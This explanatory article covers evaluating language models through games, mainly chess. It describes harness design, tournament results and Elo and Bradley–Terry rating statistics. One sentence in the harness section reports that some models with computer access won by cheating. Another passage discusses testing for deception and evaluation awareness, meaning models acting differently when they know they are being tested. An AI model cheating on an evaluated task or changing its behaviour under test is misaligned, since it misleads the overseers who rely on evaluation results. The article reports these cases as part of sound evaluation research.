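# Games, adversarial tests and virtual worlds as evaluations of AI systems

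## Why evaluators turned from fixed questions to games

Game-based evaluation tests AI systems by having them play against each other, solve puzzles whose rules they must work out, or act in a simulated world they share with other systems. Since 2025, researchers and companies have used it mainly on large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before then, they had mostly given these models written tests, but they began turning to games because written tests become less useful over time.

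### Benchmarks and how they wear out

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt (2025) describes the basic method as splitting the data in two, letting developers do as they like with the training set, and ranking their models on the test set, with developers competing on the ranking. A fuller definition is useful for language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, the metric is whether the answer matches exactly, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. People mainly care about the phenomenon, and a test's construct validity is how far its scores give evidence about it.

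Benchmarks have shaped AI research as a whole. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech test on which the AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods, a result that helped make funding scarce for decades. It also describes ImageNet, the 2012 image-recognition contest that set off the deep learning boom. Language models now beat new tests within months.

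A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Suppose the top model gets 92% on a test of 400 questions and the fifth-best gets 90%. The standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, so luck alone could easily produce the gap. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by its standard error. The index approaches 1 as the models become indistinguishable. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, the paper's threshold for high saturation.

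That count depends on how the error formula treats test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. This gives the imaginary 400-question test a saturation score of 0.95, which is very high, while the plain number gives 0.38, which is moderate. When they switched to the plain number, only 18% of their benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, though the order from least to most saturated changed little. The figure of "nearly half" is therefore uncertain, but the finding that older tests and smaller tests were more saturated is more reliable. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation can also be good news, since a valid test that every model passes may show that models have mastered the task.

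Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A high score on a contaminated test doesn't show that the model has the ability being tested, because it may be recalling answers rather than working them out. Filters that look for matching text miss most paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found equivalents of every problem in one popular programming test within an open training corpus, and standard filters caught under 1% of them.

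### What a game seems to fix

Google made a short case for games in August 2025, when it announced a competition platform for AI models on Kaggle, its data-science site. *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* proposes games as a remedy for two problems with fixed questions. Models may have memorised the answers, and they can score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them.

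Unlike a written question, a game changes as it is played. After a dozen moves of chess, the players have often reached a position that no book contains. Games protect against memorised answers better than against memorised advice, because chess openings, poker charts and annotated games fill the internet. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) point out in *GENSTRAT* that contamination remains hard to rule out for famous games.

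A game also has a result that anyone can check. The rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate, so the evaluator needs neither a human panel nor an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' output). Google contrasts this with tests in which people vote for the answer they prefer, which don't become outdated but depend on the voters' tastes. The advantage shrinks in games with less clearly defined ways to win. A simulated town has no equivalent of checkmate, so somebody has to decide what counts as doing well there.

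Finally, games get harder as opponents improve, without anyone having to write harder questions. But the scores are relative, so a model can place first among eight weak players and still play badly. A test that adapts to the models taking it also does not necessarily keep getting harder. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds in benchmarks that alternate between training a model and collecting new examples to defeat it. The proof concerns collected data rather than matches, so it applies to games only by analogy.

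### Programs built to play, and models asked to play

Games were a yardstick for AI long before language models. By 2019, according to Brown and Sandholm (2019), programs had passed the best humans at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker. Three systems mark the later part of that history:

- AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it with showing that one architecture could be both general and strong across the three.
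- Libratus (2017) was the first program to defeat top humans at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of poker with unrestricted bets, as Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, record.
- CICERO (2022) reached human level at Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and conquest, by joining a language model to planning and reinforcement learning, as *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022) describes.

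Engineers designed AlphaZero and Stockfish to play games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish, a conventional chess program, examined about 70 million. A general-purpose language model has no such search built in. It reads a description of the board and writes a move. Google acknowledged in 2025 that Stockfish or AlphaZero would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". Evaluators still have language models play chess to see how they handle a game they were not designed around.

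A language model cannot play a game by itself, so every game-based test needs a harness, the software around the model that determines what it is shown, what tools and memory it has, and what happens when it makes an error. A harness may list the legal moves or leave the model to work them out, and it may forfeit the game after an illegal move or allow three more tries. Either choice can change the result even if the model stays the same, so a score depends on both the model and the harness. When the harness runs the model in a loop, so that it acts, sees what happened and acts again, researchers call the combination an agent. In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), for instance, each agent consists of a language model in such a loop with a set of tools, three kinds of stored memory and an assigned role.

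### Four formats

The simplest format is a match between models. Google's Kaggle Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a chess knockout among eight models. A second format withholds the rules. In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, a player gets a small turn-based game with no instructions and no stated goal. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave launch scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the leading AI models of the time.

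Other evaluators use procedural generation, in which a program produces new games or tasks from a random seed. GENSTRAT (May 2026) uses it to create betting games that no model is likely to have encountered. The least structured format is the shared virtual world. In Emergence World, also from May 2026, agents operated for fifteen days in simulated towns where they could talk, fight and vote on laws.

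### Rock, paper, scissors and the idea of unbeatable play

Interpreting the results of the stricter games requires some game theory, nearly all of which can be explained with rock-paper-scissors. It is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. It is also a game of imperfect information, meaning that some facts are hidden, because neither player sees the other's choice in time to react. Poker is a game of imperfect information too, because players have hidden cards. Chess is a game of perfect information, in which every player sees everything.

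In rock-paper-scissors, a win can be scored as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. The best response to a fixed opponent is the strategy that earns the most against that opponent. Against a player who always shows rock, the best response is to show paper every time, which earns +1 a round. If the player instead shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper is still the best response, but it wins only half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +¼. If the player picks all three at random with equal chances, every reply averages zero.

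Two players who both choose at random in this way are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. It gives a fixed point from which to measure weakness. The exploitability of a strategy is how much a best response could win from it beyond what equilibrium play would concede. Brown and Sandholm write it as

exploitability(σ) = u(σ\*) − u(σ, BR(σ))

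where σ is the player's strategy, u(σ\*) is what the player would expect at equilibrium, and u(σ, BR(σ)) is what the player expects against a best response. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium value is 0. Always showing rock therefore has an exploitability of 0 − (−1) = 1, the half-rock mixture has ¼, and uniform random play has 0.

Low exploitability does not guarantee a high place in a league. Suppose the always-rock player competes against one uniform random player and two players who always show scissors. The always-rock player beats both scissors players every round, breaks even on average with the random player and finishes top. The random player finishes on zero, although nobody can beat it on average. If a player who always shows paper joins, the always-rock player's lead shrinks. League tables of language models have the same weakness, because they measure success only against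 the opponents who happened to enter. In more complex games, an equilibrium player does better than break even against opponents who blunder, even without trying to exploit them.

Hidden information also makes single moves hard to grade. In an example from Brown and Sandholm, only the first player sees a coin. That player can either sell it, gaining 50 cents if it shows heads and paying 50 cents if it shows tails, or bet a dollar that the second player will guess the side wrong. The second player's best policy is to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. If the two sale prices are swapped, the best policy becomes 75% heads and 25% tails, even though the rules for guessing are the same. An evaluator can use an engine to judge a single chess move, but a bluff in poker may be right as part of one overall strategy and wrong as part of another.

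These guarantees hold only for two-player zero-sum games. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to show how they fail in larger groups. In this game, several players each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out an equilibrium independently, they will probably end up badly spaced. Theory therefore provides no unbeatable strategy against which to measure a model in a seven-player negotiation or a town full of agents.

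### Four claims that a result may have to support

A chess win or a peaceful simulated town can be evidence for different claims, and published work often fails to distinguish them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that about half offered evidence that the test measured what it was meant to, and 16% used error estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

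The narrowest claim evaluators can make from a model's game results is that it is good at that game. To support this claim, they need enough games to outweigh luck, opponents of known strength, and the same harness for every model, or at least a description of how the harnesses differ.

The claim that a model reasons well in general is much stronger than the claim that it plays a game well. Google makes the stronger claim when it calls games "a robust signal" of models' "general problem-solving intelligence". AlphaZero is a counterexample, since it plays chess at a superhuman level but can't do anything outside its games. A language model also writes code and answers questions, so its play might well draw on abilities that it uses elsewhere. Testing this requires evidence from outside the game that scores predict performance on unfamiliar tasks, after allowing for what the model could have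 remembered. Using new rules reduces the memory problem, but it doesn't establish whether skill at newly invented card games extends beyond card games.

Some evaluators want to know how a model is disposed to behave, for example whether it tends to deceive. Winning a game does not measure this, and the game's rules can mislead the evaluator. In Werewolf, a talking game in which an informed minority hides among an uninformed majority, a hidden player who never lies is playing badly, so a lie shows that the model can deceive when the game calls for it. To call this a disposition, an evaluator would have to find that the model still deceives when the wording changes and in settings that do not reward deception. The evaluator also has to consider evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. A model may act differently when it treats a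 situation as a game than when it does not.

The last claim concerns how a group of models will behave. Testing the models one at a time cannot establish it, because Akkil and colleagues report that agents running on the same model acted differently in a town of mixed models than in a town with only that model. Judging a model by what happens to its town is just as risky, because the town may have collapsed because of one early quarrel and not the model's character. Agents that share a world influence one another, so ten agents exchanging thousands of messages still make up a single run of the experiment. Only repeated runs with the same starting conditions can show how much of the outcome was chance.

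## Setting up a chess match between language models

The design of the harness for a chess match determines how much the test depends on each of these abilities: keeping track of where the pieces are (board tracking), following the rules, and choosing a good move from the legal ones.

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, the technical report on Google's Kaggle platform, give a sample prompt from late in a game. It contains this position:

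`8/8/8/1p3r2/8/5k1K/8/8 b`

The format is Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN. It lists the board row by row from the top, with numbers for empty squares, small letters for Black's pieces and capitals for White's. Black has a pawn on b5, a rook on f5 and a king on f3. White has only a king, on h3, and the final "b" means that Black is to move. Black has 15 legal moves, and one of them, rook to h5, is checkmate. A model that plays the rook to f8 instead has read the board and followed the rules but chosen a bad move. A king move to g3 is illegal because it would put the two kings side by side, but the error is harder to diagnose, since the model may have failed to apply that rule or lost track of White's king.

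An evaluator can check whether a model can follow the position by asking about the board directly. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) contains 3,500 questions for this kind of diagnosis. Of these, 1,100 cover only the rules and the board, for example by asking the model to list a piece's legal moves or write out the position after up to 15 further moves. Another 900 ask for the best move in a short puzzle.

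Two other projects test whole games. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) has models play a computer opponent, and *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) has them play mainly each other. The three set-ups differ in almost every respect.

| | Kaggle Game Arena | LLM Chess | ChessArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | FEN and every move so far | A drawing of the board in text characters, on request | FEN and the last ten moves, or moves only in "blindfold" games |
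| Legal moves | Never listed | Listed on request | Listed for most models |
| Opponents | Other models | A random player, then an engine | Other models, a random player and a human-like engine |
| Games | 40 per pair of models | 30 against the random player and 30 at each engine level | About 30 per model |

### Showing the board

If the model gets only a list of moves, it has to work out the position by following every move from the start, so the test depends heavily on how well it tracks the board. A position string (FEN) removes most of that work. Game Arena supplies both because some models available at its launch struggled with FEN but handled the move list well. A picture of the board also requires the model to read an image. Wen and colleagues note that earlier studies repeatedly found gaps between models' results on the same material as text and as images, so a buyer who needs an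 assistant to read a photographed board can learn little from a rating based on text-only games.

Kolasani and colleagues left out the game's history because the best move should depend only on the current position. But under their rules a game is drawn when a position occurs five times, and a model without the history cannot detect the repetition. Liu and colleagues added the last ten moves after many of their games ended in this kind of draw.

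The format of the reply can cause failures too. In ordinary chess notation, "Nd2" means that a knight moves to d2, but if two knights can reach that square, the player has to specify which. Game Arena's harness accepts moves with small errors of this kind. ChessQA avoids them by using the starting and ending squares, as in "b1d2".

### Legal moves and second chances

Listing the legal moves in the prompt removes most of the need to know the rules, because a model can pick any move on the list without understanding the board. Liu and colleagues gave the list to nearly all their models, which could not play effectively without it. Several still made illegal moves more than 5% of the time. An illegal move is better evidence of poor instruction-following than of poor chess when the prompt lists the legal moves.

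Game Arena gives a model three retries after an illegal move and tells it only that the move was not legal. If all four attempts are illegal, the model loses the game. The number of retries can matter more than anything else in the harness. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are illegal, independently of one another, and a game lasts 40 moves. With no retries, the model would forfeit 98.5% of its games, since 1 − 0.9⁴⁰ = 0.985. With three, it would forfeit 0.4%. Real errors are not independent, because a model that has misread the board will often misread it again. Retries therefore help less than this in practice, but they can still let a model finish nearly all its games when it would otherwise finish very few.

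An evaluator who allows retries should publish how many each model used. In Game Arena, the best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. A common mistake was leaving the king in check. The LLM Chess project's page, *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, lists erroneous replies per 1,000 moves separately from wins.

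### Reasoning, tools and time

Game Arena prompts the model to reason step by step before each move. The next prompt contains the position and the moves but not that reasoning, so the model has to work out its plan again every turn. Keeping the earlier reasoning would test whether a model can stick to a plan, but a mistake about the board could then carry over from one move to the next. ChessArena's "bullet" mode instead rejects any reply that contains reasoning, and nearly all models played poorly in it.

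Game Arena does not let models use tools. A model that can run code could load a chess engine, and its results would then reflect its ability to find and operate the engine rather than its ability to play chess. Some models with access to a computer have also won by cheating.

Every harness also needs limits on length and time, and these can decide games. LLM Chess declares a draw after 100 moves by each side, and a model loses if it goes through ten rounds of messages without moving. Kolasani and colleagues discarded games against the random player that failed for technical reasons, such as timeouts. They counted such games when the opponent was the engine, to reflect what a user would experience, so a slow connection could lower a model's rating even if the model played just as well.

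### The Kaggle exhibition and the leaderboard

Game Arena opened with a knockout tournament on 5–7 August 2025 between eight models: o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Claude 4 Opus from Anthropic, Grok 4 from xAI, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. All four quarter-finals ended 4–0, as did the final, in which o3 beat Grok 4. Four games are too few to measure how much stronger one player is than another.

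Many of the early games ended in forfeits. In *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, PedroPinhata (2025) reports for Chess.com that Kimi K2 forfeited all four of its games through illegal moves, none lasting more than eight moves. Sometimes it tracked every piece correctly but moved one illegally, and at other times it misread the position. Only one of the first day's four matches had more checkmates than forfeits. In the Spectator column *LLM chess*, McShane (2025) reports that most games over the whole event ended in checkmate.

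Kaggle took the rankings from a league separate from the exhibition, in which every model played every other, mostly off-screen. Sources disagree about how many games each pair played. At the launch, Google promised "over a hundred matches" between each pair. Shortly after the event, Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) quoted the organisers as saying "40+ matches per pairing", and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe 40, with each model playing White in 20. Forty is the better figure because it describes games actually played. The first list put o3 at an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 at 1395. These are Elo ratings, which are fitted to results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their share of the points.

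Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's newer models had overtaken both by February 2026. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give Gemini 3 Pro a rating of 1325, Gemini 3 Flash 1297, o3 1009, GPT-5.2 933 and Grok 4 773. Claude Opus 4.5 came much lower at 236, and DeepSeek V3.2 was last at 0. The platform sets its lowest-rated model to 0 and measures the others from there, so these ratings cannot be compared with o3's earlier 1686, and o3 did not become weaker when its rating fell to 1009. The 95% intervals of the top two overlap almost completely, so their order is uncertain, but both are clearly ahead of o3.

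Google's research company DeepMind designed the harness on which Google's models now lead. The harness and the game records are public, so other groups can check the result, but repeating it would be expensive. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports that a game often cost more than $15 with GPT-5.6-Sol, a recent OpenAI model, at high reasoning effort. At $15 a game, entering one such model in a league of eleven, with 40 games against each of the others, would cost about $6,000.

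### Playing a random opponent

Kolasani and colleagues first checked whether models could finish a game. They tested over 50 models against a player that picks legal moves at random, and many did badly even though they could ask for a list of legal moves. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, won 45.4% of their games and lost 24.4% through errors in following instructions. Other models won 0.7% and lost 71.9% through such errors. These averages exclude more than ten models that scored zero.

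An overall score can hide opposite weaknesses, as it did for GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o made no fatal errors in its 30 games against the random player, but it won only one, lost two and drew 27, most of them apparently because the game reached the length limit. R1 checkmated its opponent seven times but forfeited 18 games. With draws counting as half a win, GPT-4o scored 48% and R1 32%. GPT-4o ranked higher despite hardly ever winning, because it followed the harness's instructions better.

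The strongest models went on to play Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. In these games o3, at its low reasoning setting, reached a rating of 758 on a scale based on the website Chess.com, slightly above the average player there. Kaggle's estimate for o3 was more than 900 points higher, and neither figure is definitive. Part of the gap may come from differences in the reasoning setting, the harness and the way each project converted its results to a scale for human players.

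ChessArena, which appeared in September 2025 and at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, covers 13 models and over 800 games. Besides the bullet and blindfold modes, it has "blitz", in which written reasoning is optional, and "standard", in which it is required. Most models did best in blitz and standard, though a few, including o3, still played competently in blindfold games. No model could beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates human amateurs and is rated about 1600 on the website Lichess. Some models did worse than the random player, mainly because they forfeited after illegal moves.

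When Liu and colleagues asked about single positions, most of the reasoning models tested, such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, could identify pieces and list their legal moves almost perfectly. Ignorance of the rules is therefore a poor explanation for these models' losses to Maia-1100. They must lose mostly because they choose weak moves or become less accurate over a long game.

### Results from newer models

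Both studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, so their conclusions about playing strength are out of date. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 on the Lichess scale, after each played 32 games against engines. A player rated 2201 should score about 97% against one rated 1600. The two tests used different harnesses, and 32 games leave a wide margin of error, but it would be surprising if Maia-1100 still beat every language model.

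Testing models on single positions is a cheaper way to follow this progress than having them play full games. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a set of 100 positions, each with one best move according to Stockfish. The model receives each position as FEN and submits one move, with no retries and no opponent, so a mistake in one position does not affect the next. When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the best model scored below 40%. Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. Players rated 2400 and 2035 scored 75%, while a player rated 2265 scored 50%. With only 20 puzzles each, chance could explain why the player rated 2265 did worse than the one rated 2035.

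Epoch AI released version 2 of the test in October 2026 and re-ran every model it could. An outside audit had found that several configurations of Claude often ran out of output tokens (word fragments) before submitting a move, which version 1 counted as no answer. The new harness prompts a model to continue when its reply is cut off. If the model uses up the full budget of a million tokens, the harness prompts it for an immediate move at the lowest reasoning effort. The harness also compares the submitted move directly with the answer key, whereas version 1 used an LLM judge to extract the move from the model's text. The score now better reflects whether a model can find the right move, although a rushed final guess can still earn a point.

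Epoch AI describes the scores in the two versions as broadly similar but not exactly comparable, and it no longer shows the old ones. Joining the two series to track a model from 2025 to late 2026 would therefore be unreliable. Bhaskar and colleagues recently tested models on a different set of 1,000 tactical puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a serious mistake on the first move in 82.5% of them, and GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 81.9%. These figures aren't comparable with Epoch AI's 40% either, because Bhaskar and colleagues accept any move that lowers the expected win rate by less than 10%, while Epoch AI accepts only the single best move.

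### Queen and the engine inside it

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton took these measurements to compare other models with their own, Queen, which plays chess and explains its moves in English. Queen's rating of 2697 is close to that of a typical grandmaster on Lichess. It is far smaller than Gemini or GPT, but it contains a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. This network reads the position, and SmolLM3, a small general language model, uses the network's internal data as it writes. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), the paper rates the Leela network alone at 2987, 290 points above Queen.

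Without the engine network, the language model was rated 514. Novaknown subtracts this from 2697 and concludes that removing the engine lowers the rating by 2,183 points. But the Princeton group removed the network from an early version of Queen, which was rated 1782 with the network in place, so the two figures come from different stages of training. The rating method also assigns 514 to any player that loses all 32 games, so the number doesn't measure the model's strength. An unrelated chess model that lost all 32 received the same rating. The test shows that the early version lost every game without the engine network.

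The language model also had to be trained to interpret the network's data. When the Princeton group kept the network but skipped this training, the resulting version was also rated 514. On the tactical puzzles, the early Queen avoided a mistake on its first move 73.9% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the version without the network and 1.3% for the version without the training.

The group also checked whether Queen simply copies Leela's choices. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This is limited evidence of independence, because a small disturbance can change the choice between nearly equal moves. Queen's move was still among Leela's top five in about 85% of the positions.

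Queen's rating is therefore evidence about a language model with an engine network inside it, and a league table that lists it beside Gemini compares it to language models without one. Before crediting a language model with a result, the evaluator needs to know whether an engine, a search program or a tool supplied the moves, which is unclear for any entry whose maker does not describe its parts.

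### Recalled openings and new positions

Contamination is still possible in the opening of a chess game. Liu and colleagues argue that chess virtually rules it out because there are about 10⁴⁷ possible positions, but that argument applies to the middle of a game. McShane notes that almost all the exhibition games began with the Sicilian Defence. In the game from the final that McShane prints, the first nine moves by each side match those in the sample game printed by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues. In McShane's game, o3 then blundered its queen on move 12, and Grok 4 gave away its own four moves later.

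The league games follow a similar pattern. Stockfish rated the models roughly equal early on, but their chances diverged in the middle of the game. Among models that needed many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute this partly to memorised openings. Later positions can also be harder to track for other reasons, such as their distance from the familiar starting position, so the timing of the errors does not prove how much the models had memorised.

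To vary the openings, Kaggle ran a second league in which each game began from one of 20 popular positions, reached after one move by each side. The two Gemini 3 models swapped places at the top, and the rest of the order stayed the same. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one favourite opening, but it may still depend on memorised openings, because a model can recall theory for other popular openings as easily as for the Sicilian.

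Unfamiliar positions are a stricter test. Epoch AI's generator plays the first six moves by each side at random before handing over to Stockfish, so the game leaves the opening books at once. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compares familiar positions with ones that deliberately break known patterns. In one familiar position, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning followed a known opening line. In an unfamiliar one, it ignored a check and proposed an illegal move, but with more reasoning it recognised the check. These examples don't establish error rates, but they suggest that the effect of unfamiliarity depends on how long a model reasons, so an evaluator should keep the reasoning setting fixed when comparing the two kinds of position.

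Even a new position contains familiar patterns, because forks, pins and basic endgames recur in many games. A model that relies on these patterns can still be good at chess, since human experts rely on them too, but its play is weaker evidence that it reasons well in general.

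## Turning results into ratings

A league of 39 models has 741 pairings. Evaluators usually condense so many results into one rating per model, most often on the scale that Arpad Elo designed for human chess players.

### Fitting ratings to a table of results

If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B on this scale, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players should score 50% each. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%, a lead of 200 to 76% and a lead of 400 to 91%.

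The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each player a positive strength s and puts A's chance of beating B at s_A/(s_A + s_B). A player of strength 2 should therefore win two games out of three against a player of strength 1. Setting s = 10^(R/400) turns this into the Elo formula, so doubling a player's strength adds about 120 points to their rating.

Suppose three models play 30 games per pair. A beats B 18–12, B beats C 18–12 and A beats C 26–4, so A has 44 wins in total, B has 30 and C has 16. As Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show, the ratings fit best when every player's expected total equals its actual total. With so few players, trial and error is enough to find them:

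| Strengths tried (A, B, C) | Expected wins, A | Expected wins, B | Expected wins, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 40.5 | 32 | 17.5 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 44 | 30 | 16 |

The last row matches the actual totals. With C's rating set at 0, B's is 120 and A's is 241. These ratings predict that A beats B 20–10 and C 24–6, which doesn't exactly match the results of the individual pairings, but chance can easily explain such differences in 30-game matches.

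Elo's original method instead updates the ratings after every game, adding 16 or 32 times the difference between the actual and expected score, so the order of the games matters. If two players start with equal ratings and win one game each, the one who won last finishes about three points ahead with a multiplier of 32. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for people, who improve or decline, but not for a fixed version of a model, which doesn't change. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) added a Bradley–Terry fit to its Elo ratings for this reason.

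Neither method uses the margin of victory. In a betting game, a win by one chip counts as much as a win by a thousand, so ranking models by chips won can give a different order.

A player that wins or loses every game has no finite rating, because the fit keeps improving as its rating moves further from its opponents' ratings. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), a chess program that lost all 30 of its games was rated −3480 in one estimate and 1220 in another. Evaluators often penalise extreme strengths during the fit, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does. This makes the rating finite, but the rating of a player that won or lost every game then depends on the penalty the evaluator chose.

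### Why a closed pool has no human scale

Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating doesn't change them. Results from a league that contains only language models can't determine where zero lies, so the evaluator has to choose it. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models set each other puzzles, gives 1000 points to whichever model comes first in alphabetical order.

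*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives Game Arena's chess ratings for November 2026, in which Gemini 4 Carbon leads 39 models with 1648 points. Kaggle sets the weakest model's rating to 0, so Carbon's rating shows only that it is 1648 points above that model, not that it plays as well as a person rated 1648, who would be a decent club player. If someone entered a model 200 points weaker than the current weakest, every other rating would rise by about 200.

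An evaluator needs at least one opponent of known strength on a human scale to place models on that scale. Kolasani and colleagues used the levels of the Dragon engine, the first five of which are rated from 250 to 750. Bhaskar and colleagues had every model play eight engines and relied on the known Lichess strength of the Leela networks.

The choice of opponent can change a rating by hundreds of points. *CHSM8* (2026) compares ratings from games against Stockfish alone with a Bradley–Terry fit to all 64,746 games in the study. In the full fit, a chess model called Matilda fell from 3009 to 2674, while the study's own models rose by about 115 points. The models that fell had done well against a weakened version of Stockfish, and that skill evidently did not carry over fully to other opponents.

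Ratings from different papers are even harder to compare. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed 13 papers on chess language models and found that only five estimated a rating. No two of those five used the same combination of rating system, opponents and number of games.

### How little a short match proves

A 4–0 win, such as o3's in the Kaggle final, is compatible with the winner being about 70 Elo points weaker than the loser. With no draws, a player that much weaker has a 40% chance of winning each game, and so wins all four with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. This is just above the 2.5% that a 95% confidence interval leaves out at the lower end.

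If two models play a hundred games without draws and win 50 each, the standard error of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or five percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%, which is roughly 70 Elo points either way. If half the games are draws, the scores vary less and the interval narrows to about 50 points either way.

| Games between equal players, no draws | 95% uncertainty in the rating difference |
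|---|---|
| 40 | ±110 points |
| 100 | ±70 points |
| 400 | ±34 points |
| 1,160 | ±20 points |

A league does better than this because each rating draws on games against every opponent. Close matches contribute most of the information. When two models are 800 points apart, the favourite should win 99% of the time, and a game between them provides about one twenty-fifth as much information as a game between equals.

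For a whole league, evaluators usually estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and refit the ratings to each sample. A model's interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of its ratings. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* does this 500 times. GPT-6 Astra's chess rating is 1437, with an interval from 1400 to 1467, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's is 1399, with an interval from 1352 to 1438. Astra cost 31 cents a move and Flash cost 1.2 cents. Because the intervals overlap, the ratings are weak evidence for paying Astra's higher price, though the two models may still differ in strength.

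Some leagues build uncertainty into the rating. Johns Hopkins APL's *Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, a ladder for programs that play a chess variant with hidden pieces, subtracts a fifth of the confidence bound from each rating, so a program gains about 20 points between its tenth and hundredth games without playing any better.

### Seats, openings and repeated games

All these calculations assume that the games are independent. Two models that choose their moves with little randomness may play almost the same game every time they start from the same position. If a hundred games consist of 20 different games played five times each, the uncertainty is that of 20 games, about 160 points either way instead of 70.

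Varied openings reduce the repetition, but some favour one side. White also has an advantage from moving first. If White scores 55% between equal players, a model that always plays White will appear 35 points too strong. Evaluators usually correct for this by playing every opening twice, with the models swapping colours. An LLM judge can be similarly biased towards whichever answer it reads first, so evaluators show it each pair of answers in both orders.

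The way the interval is calculated should match the design. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) compares models' written answers, and no pair of models meets twice on the same prompt. Its bootstrap resamples whole prompts instead of single matches, so that a few unusual prompts cannot make the results look more certain than they are. A chess evaluation can do the same by resampling openings, keeping all the games from one opening together.

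### Knockout, all-play-all and Swiss

A knockout among eight models needs only seven matches, whereas an all-play-all league needs 28, but the knockout ranks the models below first place less reliably. Even if the stronger model always won, the second-best model would miss the final of a randomly drawn knockout three times in seven because it would meet the best model earlier. First place is also unreliable when matches are short. A model with a 70% chance of winning each match wins the title only 34% of the time.

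Organisers can seed the draw to keep the favourites apart, and *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* reports that Kaggle used preliminary test matches for this. However, seeding requires some knowledge of how strong the players are, which is what the tournament is meant to measure.

An all-play-all tournament gives every model the same opponents, but the number of games grows with the square of the number of models. With 40 games per pair, 39 models would need 29,640 games, many of them mismatches. A Swiss tournament is a compromise in which everyone plays the same number of rounds and each round pairs players with similar scores, so more of the games are close. AIcrowd's *Final Tournament Format, Scoring and Tie-Breaks* describes this format for a contest between chess programs. An evaluator can fit Bradley–Terry ratings to a Swiss tournament as well, since the method doesn't require every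 pair to meet.

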